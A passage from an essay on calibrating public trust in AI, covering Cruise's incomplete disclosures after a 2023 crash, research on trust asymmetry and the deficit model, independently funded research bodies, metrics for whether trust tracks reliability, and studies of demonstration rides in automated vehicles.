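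Those payments came after people were hurt, so Robertson also wants customers to sue for fraud when a company overstates what its system can do, making overselling cost money before anyone crashes. Tesla owners in California tried this, but in October 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a group because they could not show that every buyer had seen the disputed claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether the claim was false, and the owners have asked the full court to reconsider.

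If the ruling stands, it weakens the liability argument, especially as applied to education. A message spread through websites, talks and demonstrations reaches each person differently, which makes it hard for a large group to sue together. A company can then owe a huge sum for one death but very little for leaving thousands of people somewhat overconfident.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise kept comparing its cars with human drivers after its July advertisement. On October 3, 2023, the trade press reported new research in which the company found that its taxis crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers. The night before, a Cruise taxi had dragged a pedestrian in a crash in San Francisco.

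The fullest account is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. At about 9:29 p.m. a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who had stepped into the road against the signal, and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The first news stories blamed Cruise alone. The fire department had announced that a woman was pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle but had not mentioned the Nissan, whose driver had fled. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting her. Its staff made a slowed-down version to show reporters, which ended just before the Cruise taxi reached her.

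Companies often argue that rumours spread when they stay silent, and for the first few hours that was true here. The early stories were wrong, and Cruise had the video that corrected them. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that anyone at Cruise knew about the dragging that night, except a contractor at the scene who had photographed a trail of blood.

At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues that the taxi had kept moving with the woman beneath it, and by 6:28 a.m. they had a 45-second video showing this. More than 100 employees had received the information before Cruise briefed officials later that day. In meetings with the mayor's office, the federal road-safety agency and the DMV, Cruise's staff played the full video or tried to, but none of them mentioned the dragging. Bad internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. Police,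 fire and transport officials in the city saw the whole video, and Cruise says it discussed the dragging with them.

Cruise never told reporters about the dragging or showed them the full video. Its leaders explained that they thought they owed the media less disclosure than they owed regulators. The company had begun by correcting a false story, but it went on spreading an incomplete one.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. General Motors reported its quarterly results the same day, and its chief executive told analysts that Cruise's cars were in "far fewer collisions than human drivers" (Hull and Welch, 2023). The crash would probably not have counted against Cruise by the measure in the July advertisement, because the Nissan's driver was the primary contributor.

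Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024) observed that it wrote nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Its lawyers did not interview the regulators and could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen.

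Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's honesty about one crash, not the safety of its cars in general, but the public had to rely on Cruise for both. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reported that the company paused its driverless service everywhere and that its chief executive resigned. Misleading the public was clearly bad for business, but that did not stop managers who, in one executive's words, felt "under siege" from doing it.

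### What experiments can test

Researchers can test most of these mechanisms. To test emphasis, they could show one group only Cruise's 92% figure and another group all three figures, then ask both how often they would expect a crash. The AutonoDrive experiment, which examines how people understand a driver-assistance system after different introductions to it, comes close to this. To test demonstrations, researchers could have some people ride an easy route and others a route on which the car needs help, then ask both groups to predict where the car will fail.

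To test for borrowed credibility, researchers need only give some people a lesson under a company's name and others the same lesson under a charity's. The useful measure of product training is whether participants can spot wrong answers, including those from a chatbot the course didn't use. Researchers could also check whether lessons about user error make people less likely to blame the maker for a crash.

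An experiment can't reveal facts that a sponsor withholds. The DMV says it learned about the dragging from another government agency, and Quinn Emanuel's lawyers used 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 people to reconstruct what Cruise knew.

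## The case that trust should rest on independent evidence

A passenger deciding whether to get into a Cruise taxi could not have searched 205,000 documents first. Some critics of sponsored education conclude that the public should not have to take a company's word at all. They think a company's messages matter little, even when they are honest, and that the company should make itself trustworthy and let people with no stake in the outcome check that it is.

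### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that trying to increase trust is a mistake. She said in her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She would rather people trusted the trustworthy and no one else. The clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him with their savings, and they would have lost more if they had trusted him more.

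To place trust well, a person must judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular job. O'Neill might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. A poll about teachers in general doesn't capture that distinction. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* separates attitudes, which are uniform responses to a type of person or institution, from judgements, which differ from case to case. Polls measure attitudes, so they can't show whether trust is misplaced. Popularity can't show this either, and O'Neill rejects the marketing claim that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit can't be wrong.

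Trust is also something other people give, so a company can't rebuild it directly. It can only be trustworthy and offer evidence that people can use. O'Neill gives the example of the shop where she buys socks. She trusts it because it has made itself vulnerable to her by giving refunds without asking questions. Waymo did something similar when it published its mileage, which could have embarrassed the company if its crash rate had been bad. Offering a free ride on a route the company chooses carries much less of that risk.

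O'Neill doesn't assume that public evidence leads people to trust well. In 2009 she complained that after decades of extra audits, targets and reporting rules, trust had fallen, partly because non-experts couldn't use the information. In 2013 she said that polls gave little evidence of this fall. Her complaint about unusable information may still be right, but falling trust is no longer a good argument for it.

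### Trust is easier to lose than to win

If one accident can undo years of reassurance, a company can't rely on messages to keep the public's trust. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic described the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He and his colleagues gave people 45 statements about a nuclear power plant, some good news and some bad, and asked how much each would change their trust in its managers. Eiser and White reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7 in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (2006). On average, people said bad news would lower their trust by 4.73 points and good news would raise it by 3.07.

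The good news that raised trust most was that a local board had the authority to close the plant. Encouraging the public to tour the plant raised trust less than having a government inspector on site or giving the community access to records, and contributing to local charities raised it least. People were reacting to imaginary news, so their answers may not predict what people near a real plant would do. But the answers fit the sock shop example, since the managers gained the most trust by giving outsiders power over them.

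Later tests found that the asymmetry depends on what people already think. Eiser and White gave participants 12 pieces of news, half good and half bad, about either the nuclear industry or the drug industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had more effect than good news for the nuclear industry, but less for the drug industry. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news still had more effect on people in the middle, who are presumably the people an education campaign most hopes to persuade.

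News about policies also affects trust differently from news about single events. Among the 12 pieces of news Eiser and White tested, a good policy at a nuclear plant raised trust by 1.69 points on a scale from −3 to +3, and a bad one lowered it by 1.68. A single good event raised it by only 0.83. So a company might gain more trust by adopting a binding rule than by publicising a good result. Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents likewise thought it particularly important to label modified food and make companies liable for any damage.

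People can reasonably react more strongly to a machine's failures than to its successes. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* offers an explanation. Someone who expects a machine's advice to be close to the truth learns a lot from one bad miss, but one good answer is weak evidence to someone who expects erratic advice, because erratic advice is sometimes right.

But the asymmetry is also a problem for people who want to rely on independent testing. Honest testers publish failures, and even a car much safer than human drivers will sometimes crash. If readers give each crash too much weight, accurate reports could leave them with too little trust. Self-reported trust may exaggerate the damage, though. In the experiment described in *Interacting with fallible AI*, people's performance with an AI system recovered after a period of errors, but their self-reported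 trust did not.

### Is distrust a lack of knowledge?

Slovic also denied that conflicts over risk come from public ignorance or irrationality. His view conflicts with the "deficit model", according to which people resist a technology because they don't understand it and would move towards the experts' view if they did. PAVE's director was close to this model when she called education and outreach the keys to improving trust.

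Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, was a prominent critic of the model. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) cites his work for two objections. How people use scientific knowledge depends on the context, and their attitudes also depend on whether they trust the scientists, regulators and companies involved. Someone who lives near a nuclear plant might understand reactors well but distrust the plant because its managers once falsified records. Teaching that person more about reactors wouldn't address the distrust, which might be justified.

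Allum and colleagues used 193 national surveys from 40 countries to compare people's scores on factual science quizzes with their attitudes to science and technology. Questions included whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. After allowing for age, sex and education, people whose knowledge was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely scores are spread) had attitudes that were, on average, 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 53rd.

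The correlation between scientific knowledge and attitudes was 0.14 for science in general, about zero for genetically modified food and slightly negative for environmental science. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted attitudes to modified food better than general scientific knowledge did. The link is weak, but in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries.

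The deficit model contains some truth, but ignorance of textbook science explains very little of why some people favour a technology and others don't. The surveys can't show whether teaching someone changes their mind, because they record what people know and think at only one time. A favourable attitude can also be inaccurate.

JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports a survey in which Americans understood driverless cars better than two years earlier but were no more confident in them. Commenting on the results, Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, said the cars need more than "engineering progress, larger pilots or public education". He called for transparent performance data, safeguards in how the cars are governed, clear accountability, and expansion only where the evidence supports it.

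Reimer helped found a research consortium that carmakers and insurers support, so he is not hostile to the industry. He also presents these measures as a way to achieve "durable public acceptance". O'Neill would presumably reply that acceptance is a good aim only if the cars deserve it.

### Institutions that can punish

Data and rules do little if nobody can act on them. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that public distrust of AI comes from weak regulation, not from a failure to understand the technology. People often don't know when an AI system is making a decision about them, usually lack the expertise to assess the system, and may have no way to refuse it. They therefore can't judge every system separately and have to trust or distrust the rules and enforcement around AI as a whole.

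Hospital patients take a white coat as the sign of a doctor without examining the wearer's qualifications. Knowles and Richards think trust in AI can work the same way only if there are agreed signs of a trustworthy system, known rules, and people with the power to enforce them. If those who break the rules go unpunished, the rules lose their legitimacy. Companies should therefore document their systems for expert auditors who have legal authority. Knowles and Richards also think that explaining the inner workings of AI to the public would erode trust, because it implies that each person has to do the checking.

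They give no experiment or survey to support that last claim. Their argument also fits a bank's credit-scoring software better than it fits ChatGPT, because people choose to use a chatbot and no auditor can check every answer for them.

California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permit is the kind of sanction Knowles and Richards have in mind. It gave people a reason to distrust Cruise and some assurance that an official was watching its competitors. But people can trust regulators too much, or lose trust in them for good reasons. An interviewee in *Tangled Webs of Trust* described a resident who bought noise-monitoring equipment because of a suspected breach at a site run by the energy company Cuadrilla. The interviewee said the county council, the Environment Agency and Cuadrilla were all denying there was a problem.

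### Two bodies that take industry money

Independent research needs funding, and industry has a lot of money. Two American institutes accept industry funding without giving the companies they study control of the findings.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) studies how air pollution affects health. In 1977 the Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on poor terms, and HEI's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* describes the result as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. The agency's head and the companies' chief executives looked for a better method, and in 1980 HEI began work with money from both sides. The EPA contributed $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).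 That is about the cost of the AI training academy for American teachers.

HEI's main protection is that its two main sponsors have different interests. Carmakers would save money if exhaust fumes proved harmless, while the EPA has rules to defend, so each has a reason to object if the other starts to influence the results. Health Effects Institute's *About HEI* also explains that independent experts, not sponsors, select, oversee and review the research. HEI's sister programme on energy has the same rule, although HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton among its funders. These are the institute's own accounts of its independence. The balance between carmakers and the EPA would also disappear if either side stopped paying.

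The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which checked Waymo's crash record, has a different protection against bias. Car insurers fund it, and they pay for crashes. An insurer that wrongly believed a car was safe would charge too little to cover it and lose money, so insurers want accurate figures.

That protection covers only what insurers pay for. They have little financial reason to study how much a driverless taxi helps a blind passenger. If driverless cars eventually shrink the market for car insurance, some insurers might even prefer them to fail, although the institute's favourable findings about Waymo show no sign of such a bias. A similar sponsor for chatbot research would also be harder to find, because the person who asked usually bears the consequences of a wrong answer.

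### Slow research and few readers

Independent research often arrives late. In 1986, six years after HEI began, it had started 49 projects and completed four, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Air Quality Standards*. The insurance institute's study of Waymo appeared in 2026 but used data only through the end of 2024. The delay is a bigger problem for chatbots, because the company may well have replaced the model by the time a careful study comes out.

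Independent researchers may also have to rely on the company for data, as the insurance institute did for Waymo's mileage. A law requiring every company to publish its mileage would do more to help outsiders check safety than another institute that has to ask for the figures.

Good evidence doesn't help people who never see it or can't understand it. O'Neill's example is medical consent forms, which patients sign but can't follow. Simpler information can mislead. School league tables are easy to read, but some count a top grade in one subject as equal to a top grade in any other. O'Neill doesn't accept what she calls "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", where experts get the evidence and everyone else gets publicity.

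Someone still has to teach the public what the evidence means. A useful lesson about driverless cars would cover which company and cities the good results came from. Drug researchers have tried putting a medicine's benefits and harms in a short table, called a drug facts box, and a similar table could list what a chatbot does well and badly. Users would also need practice checking answers, because a chatbot with a good overall record can still answer their question wrongly.

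AI companies could pay for this teaching on the terms carmakers accept at HEI, with independent experts choosing the material. A fair test would be whether a course could include a study in which the sponsor's chatbot did worse than a competitor's.

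## How to measure whether trust tracks reliability

A course could include that study and still leave its students no better at judging a chatbot, so researchers need to measure the course's effect. For each task, they need the system's reliability, r, which is the share of cases it gets right, and people's estimate of that share, t. To get t, they can ask people, for example, how many official letters out of 100 a chatbot would explain correctly, and divide the answer by 100.

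With r and t for several tasks, they can calculate:

- Level gap = mean(t − r). A positive number means overtrust on average, and a negative number means undertrust.
- Squared error = mean((t − r)²). Too much trust on one task can't cancel out too little on another, and large misses count for more than small ones.
- Tracking = cov(t, r) / var(r). The covariance, cov, measures how far t and r move together, and the variance, var, measures how widely r is spread. Dividing one by the other gives the slope of the best-fitting straight line on a graph of t against r. A slope of 1 means that when reliability is 10 points higher on one task than on another, trust tends to be 10 points higher too. A slope of 0 means that trust doesn't rise with reliability at all.

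### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot does three tasks with the reliability shown below. Campaign A raises trust in all three by 0.20. Campaign B teaches people which tasks the chatbot does well.

| | Reliability | Estimate before | After campaign A | After campaign B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining a letter | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Planning a train journey | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
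| Working out a tax bill | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Level gap | | −0.17 | +0.03 | −0.12 |
| Squared error | | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Tracking (slope) | | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Campaign B's squared error is less than half of campaign A's, although it leaves people a little too doubtful about everything. An ordinary survey would favor campaign A because it raises average trust by 20 points, against 5 for campaign B, and almost closes the level gap. But campaign A also triples overtrust on the chatbot's weakest task. People now expect the chatbot to get 70 tax bills in 100 right when it gets 40 right.

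Campaign A couldn't have done much better by raising every estimate by a different amount. The squared error equals the level gap squared plus the variance of (t − r), and raising every estimate equally changes only the level gap. A rise of 0.167 would close that gap but still leave a squared error of 0.037.

The slope is also more informative here than a correlation. Before either campaign, people's estimates fell by only 10 points from letters to tax bills, while reliability fell by 55. But people already ranked the three tasks in the right order, and the correlation between t and r was 0.97, so a researcher who reported only the correlation would wrongly conclude that people had nothing to learn.

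A slope of 1 doesn't show that trust is well calibrated, because people's estimates could still be 30 points too high on every task. With only three tasks, one odd result can also change the slope a lot, so a real study needs many more. Researchers should calculate the squared error for each person before averaging. If a task has a reliability of 0.8, and half the public expects a score of 1.0 while the other half expects 0.6, the average estimate is exactly right even though each person is off by 0.2.

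### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

The students Pal and colleagues interviewed used AI tools even though they doubted the answers, so researchers also need to record what people do. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, they gave their own answer, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their answer. About half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict.

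Schemmer and colleagues calculated two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. Neither rate includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Eight of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review included a plain count of how often people ended up agreeing with the AI, which doesn't separate good reliance from bad.

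With highlighting, people followed correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% without it. They rejected wrong advice 69% of the time instead of 72%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their average trust in the system was almost the same, 4.40 on a seven-point scale with highlighting and 4.45 without. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have missed the increase in how often people followed correct advice.

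Other explanations have an effect more like campaign A's. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to follow right advice but less likely to reject wrong advice. A single overall score can hide this, because people can raise it just by agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without.

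### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure people's ability to distinguish signal from noise separately from their willingness to say yes. For AI advice, H is the rate at which people follow right advice, and F is the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, is d′ = z(H) − z(F). Bias, the general reluctance to take advice, is c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

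*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions about subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a sensitivity of about 0.43, not far above zero, the score of someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. They also give a bias of about 0.63, which means people were quite reluctant to adopt the AI's answer.

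The same figures show what a campaign might achieve. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person about 34 times, and it was right in about 21 of those cases and wrong in about 13. People made the correct final decision in between 17 and 18 of the 34. That number would rise to about 20 if a campaign removed their reluctance without improving their sensitivity to whether advice was right or wrong, or if it doubled their sensitivity and left them just as reluctant.

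So a campaign that only raises trust can improve people's decisions, which counts in the sponsors' favour. Raising trust helps here because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. If the AI had been right in 13 and wrong in 21, removing people's reluctance would have led to about one fewer correct decision in every 100 cases, while doubling their sensitivity would still have led to about two more.

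### What each mistake costs

Someone can follow an AI too often or follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to measure the loss from each mistake separately. Suppose a woman and an AI disagree ten times, and the AI is right six times. She follows it seven times, four when it is right and three when it is wrong, so five of her ten decisions are correct.

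If she had still followed the AI seven times, but in the best seven cases, she would have made nine correct decisions. An ideal judge, with enough information to settle every case, would have made ten. She lost one correct decision by following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and four by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by the ideal judge's advantage over always siding with the AI or always siding with the person, whichever is better.

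Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the American law-school entrance test with an AI's help. People relied on the AI too much, as the original researchers had suspected, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss in their scores came instead from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues' main estimate of the ideal judge's score is an upper limit, so it exaggerates how much people could improve, but they reached the same conclusions with a more conservative estimate.

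A campaign that only lowered trust would have done little for those participants, who needed to know which questions the AI tended to get wrong. In a hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that they would have done better by always deferring to it. They were better at choosing when to rely on the AI if the researchers told them how accurate it was than if they saw a heatmap of important words. A course could easily include an accuracy figure if the sponsor were willing to publish one.

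### How well people judge chatbots' answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared language models' accuracy with users' estimates of it. In their main experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from one of three models and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most were not experts in the subjects, so they had to judge largely from the text.

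To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues grouped the estimates into bands and compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were correct. For GPT-3.5, people's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. The model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, was off by 10 points. Users don't normally see this probability. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between people's confidence and the model's a "calibration gap".

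The study also measured how often people rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. They did so about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the models' internal confidence, the figure was 75% to 78%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The result about telling right answers from wrong ones is more convincing than the result about overconfidence, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 85% of a large set of trivia questions but only 63% of those used in the experiment. A participant who knew the model well and expected 85% would have looked 22 points overconfident.

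People judged the model's reliability better when the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" on shaky answers. For GPT-3.5, their average error fell to 15 points. But their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because they could know that the model was probably wrong without knowing the right answer. The three models are also old. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that newer models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, so telling users a model's confidence would pass on some of that overconfidence.

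### What trust scales and polls leave out

Most published research on trust uses questionnaires with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on such a questionnaire followed an AI's recommendations more often, but the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation between people in how often they did so.

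A bigger problem is that trust scores and reliability are in different units. Schemmer and colleagues' participants rated their trust at about 4.4 out of 7, and subtracting a reliability of 0.86 from that would not give the level gap. The scales are more useful for measuring tracking. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes tests of a 12-question scale and a three-question version, in which scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. If people rate a reliable system and an unreliable one on the same scale, the difference in scores shows whether they noticed the difference in reliability, but not whether they trust either system the right amount.

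Opinion polls usually ask about "AI" or about companies in general, which is too vague to show whether trust tracks reliability. Pollsters could cheaply fix much of this by asking how often a specific system gets a specific task right, then asking the same about a task it does badly. They would still need an independent measure of the system's accuracy on each task to compare with the answers.

### Measuring reliability

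A system's reliability is often harder to measure than the public's opinion of it. Developers test their own systems and can choose tests on which they do well. A general test may also reveal little about a particular use. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that warns users when their estimated trust is too far from the system's estimated trustworthiness. They used it for legal, financial and hiring questions, but its estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score, which they count as a defect of their design. A company makes the same mistake when it advertises a benchmark score to people who want help with a tenancy dispute.

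Test conditions matter just as much. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI system that was right about 86% of reviews in general, but they chose reviews for the experiment so that it was right about only 50%, which gave them plenty of errors to study. Either number could be the right value of r, depending on which reviews people will see. For a chatbot, the test questions should resemble what ordinary users type and leave out the details that users forget to mention.

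Showing that a failure is rare takes a very large test. If a chatbot answers 300 questions about drug doses without a dangerous mistake, its true rate of dangerous mistakes could still be as high as about 1 in 100, since at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of making none in 300 answers. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions without a dangerous mistake.

The squared error can also be tiny when people badly misjudge how often rare failures happen. Someone who thinks a car completes 99% of its trips safely when the true figure is 99.99% is off by less than one percentage point but expects 100 times as many failures as there are. Asking people to compare the car's crash rate with that of human drivers avoids this problem.

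Reliability also changes whenever a company releases a new model. Suppose the chatbot in the worked example improves from 0.40 to 0.75 on tax bills a few months after the campaigns, and nobody's estimates change. Campaign A's squared error falls to 0.009 and campaign B's rises to 0.068, so campaign A moves ahead by luck. A good course would therefore have to give people a way to find out when its lessons are out of date, and any study has to record which version of the model it tested.

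For some questions, r doesn't exist. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* gives the example of a hiker who asks an AI for the shorter of two paths in a gathering storm. The AI answers correctly, but the hiker slips on the wet, exposed path and is hurt. Someone can check the length of a path, but whether to walk on at all depends on the hiker's aims and on things nobody could know in advance. People ask chatbots many questions of this second kind, such as ones about careers and relationships, and none of the formulas apply to them. An AI can also change what a person wants, which leaves no fixed standard for judging its advice.

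### A trial of a campaign

OpenAI's workshops for older adults would suit a randomized trial. If more people applied than there were places, a lottery could assign each applicant to OpenAI's workshop, one of the same length written by people with no stake in the company, or a waiting list. Random assignment matters because people who choose to attend a ChatGPT workshop probably differ from those who don't.

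The waiting list is there because people's estimates of a system's accuracy can drift without any teaching. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people who worked with a system that identified objects in pictures came to think it was getting less accurate. In a similar experiment with a system that sorted texts by topic, people thought it was getting more accurate. Neither system's accuracy changed. With only a before-and-after survey, researchers could easily mistake a drift like this for the effect of a campaign.

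Including the independently written workshop lets us separate the sponsor's influence from the effect of teaching in general. If the defenders of sponsored education are right, both workshops should reduce people's squared error by about the same amount. If the critics are right, people who took the sponsor's workshop should overtrust the chatbot more, especially on the tasks it does badly.

Participants should judge several systems, including a competitor's chatbot and an older, weaker one. An outside laboratory would measure each system's reliability on the same tasks at about the same time. Some tasks should be ones neither workshop covered, to show whether people learned to judge a chatbot or only memorised a list.

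Every participant would estimate how often each system gets each task right. They would then answer some questions, see a system's advice and decide whether to change their answers. Researchers could use these decisions to calculate how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Asking for a first answer probably makes people think harder than they would at home, so on other questions participants could go straight to the chatbot while researchers record whether they check its answers.

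The trial would have to be large. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, only about four of the 16 reviews were cases where a participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. With so few useful cases per person, 199 people were barely enough to detect a nine-point difference. A trial comparing two fairly similar workshops would need more questions per person and probably many hundreds of people in each group.

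Researchers should test everyone again after about three months, when some of the teaching will have worn off and the company may have replaced the model. The laboratory would have to measure the model's reliability again at the same time, because a well-informed person could look wrong when compared with the old figures.

The sponsor could pay for all this, but it shouldn't hold the data, do the analysis or decide whether to publish. The researchers should also announce their main measure before the trial starts. Otherwise, a sponsor that had run campaign A could report that the campaign almost closed the level gap and leave out the tax bills.

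## Does riding in or using a system teach people its limits?

Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults from February 2026. Among the 5% who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% expected to feel extremely or very comfortable in one. Among people who hadn't, the figure was 5%.

That difference could exist even if no ride changed anyone's mind, because people mostly choose whether to ride, which researchers call self-selection. Of every 100 adults, about seven are extremely or very comfortable, and two of those seven have been in a driverless car, compared with three of the other 93. If rides had no effect, the survey would mean only that people who like driverless cars are about nine times as likely as others to try one, which is plausible.

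Riders also differ from other people in age, sex and income. In the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey, which the TBD National Center published, 10.2% of men and 4.1% of women had ridden in a self-driving vehicle. Riding was most common among people aged 25 to 44, those with a master's degree or higher, and residents of the West, where most commercial services operate.

### Before and after a ride

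Surveying the same people before and after a ride avoids comparing riders with non-riders, but it doesn't help much if only enthusiasts sign up. SAE International, an engineering association for the vehicle industry, ran the largest study of this kind. Between November 2017 and April 2019, SAE and its industry partners gave more than 2,000 free rides at four events in Michigan, California and Florida. SAE explained in *SAE Demo Days* that "public acceptance is critical" to self-driving cars.

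The rides lasted about ten minutes and produced 1,395 surveys, according to SAE International's *SAE survey* (2019). WardsAuto reported that 82% of the riders were enthusiastic beforehand, and *Drivers Are Warming Up to Autonomous Technology but Only When it Works* put the figure afterwards at about 88%. Riders also looked at displays and talked to experts, so the ride itself may not explain this small rise. A human driver sat in every car, and Digital Trends reported that 92% of riders thought an emergency switch for taking control was essential.

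SAE's results don't contradict surveys showing public distrust, although SAE announced that they largely did. Those surveys sampled the public, while SAE surveyed people who had volunteered for a ride. Volunteers filled every place within a couple of days, so SAE could have run a much better study at little cost by randomly assigning them to early or late rides and surveying both groups after the early rides but before the late ones.

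Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety*, found a much bigger change after a much shorter ride. They took 166 people attending a Florida conference on automated vehicles for two trips each along a route of about 200 metres, in a car that their own university laboratory had developed. The share who agreed or strongly agreed that such cars were safe rose from 43% (72 people) before the rides to 79% (131 people) afterwards. Shi and colleagues suggested aiming demonstration rides at people with high incomes, whose opinions seemed easier to improve.

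Trust can rise without changing what people plan to do. In *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave 300 students a ride in a car that could drive itself under some conditions. Afterwards, the students trusted self-driving cars more and rated them more useful and easier to use, but they were no more inclined to use one.

The ride closest to everyday experience was in a commercial taxi with nobody at the wheel. In *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues took 30 people on their first driverless trip, about 15 kilometres through the Chinese city of Guangzhou in a Pony.ai taxi. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. The trips avoided the rush hour, two experimenters came along, and every ride went smoothly. The trust questionnaire included statements about complex traffic and terrible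 weather, but the paper reports only the average across all six statements, so it doesn't show whether passengers became more confident about conditions they hadn't seen.

None of these four studies had a control group, so some of the increase in trust could come from the event around the ride or from passengers' wish to be polite to their hosts. None checked passengers' beliefs about how often the cars crash, or which situations they handle badly, against a record. The studies fairly consistently found more trust after a smooth ride, a result sponsors would welcome, but they can't show whether passengers became better judges of the car.

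### Drivers who discovered limits

*Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry drove Teslas, Mercedes and Volvos with driver-assistance systems. Each person drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, a city road and a country road, and also rode as a passenger. Before the drive, just after it and two weeks later, they rated how far they would trust the car to handle 12 situations without their help, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

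Walker and colleagues knew roughly what the cars could do, so they could check whether trust had moved in the right direction. It changed clearly between the first two surveys in seven situations:

| Situation | Could the cars handle it? | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping lane and distance in normal traffic | Yes | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| Car in front brakes hard | Yes | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
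| Curve on a motorway | Not always | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Heavy rain | Often not | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
| Lane ends and the car must merge | No | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
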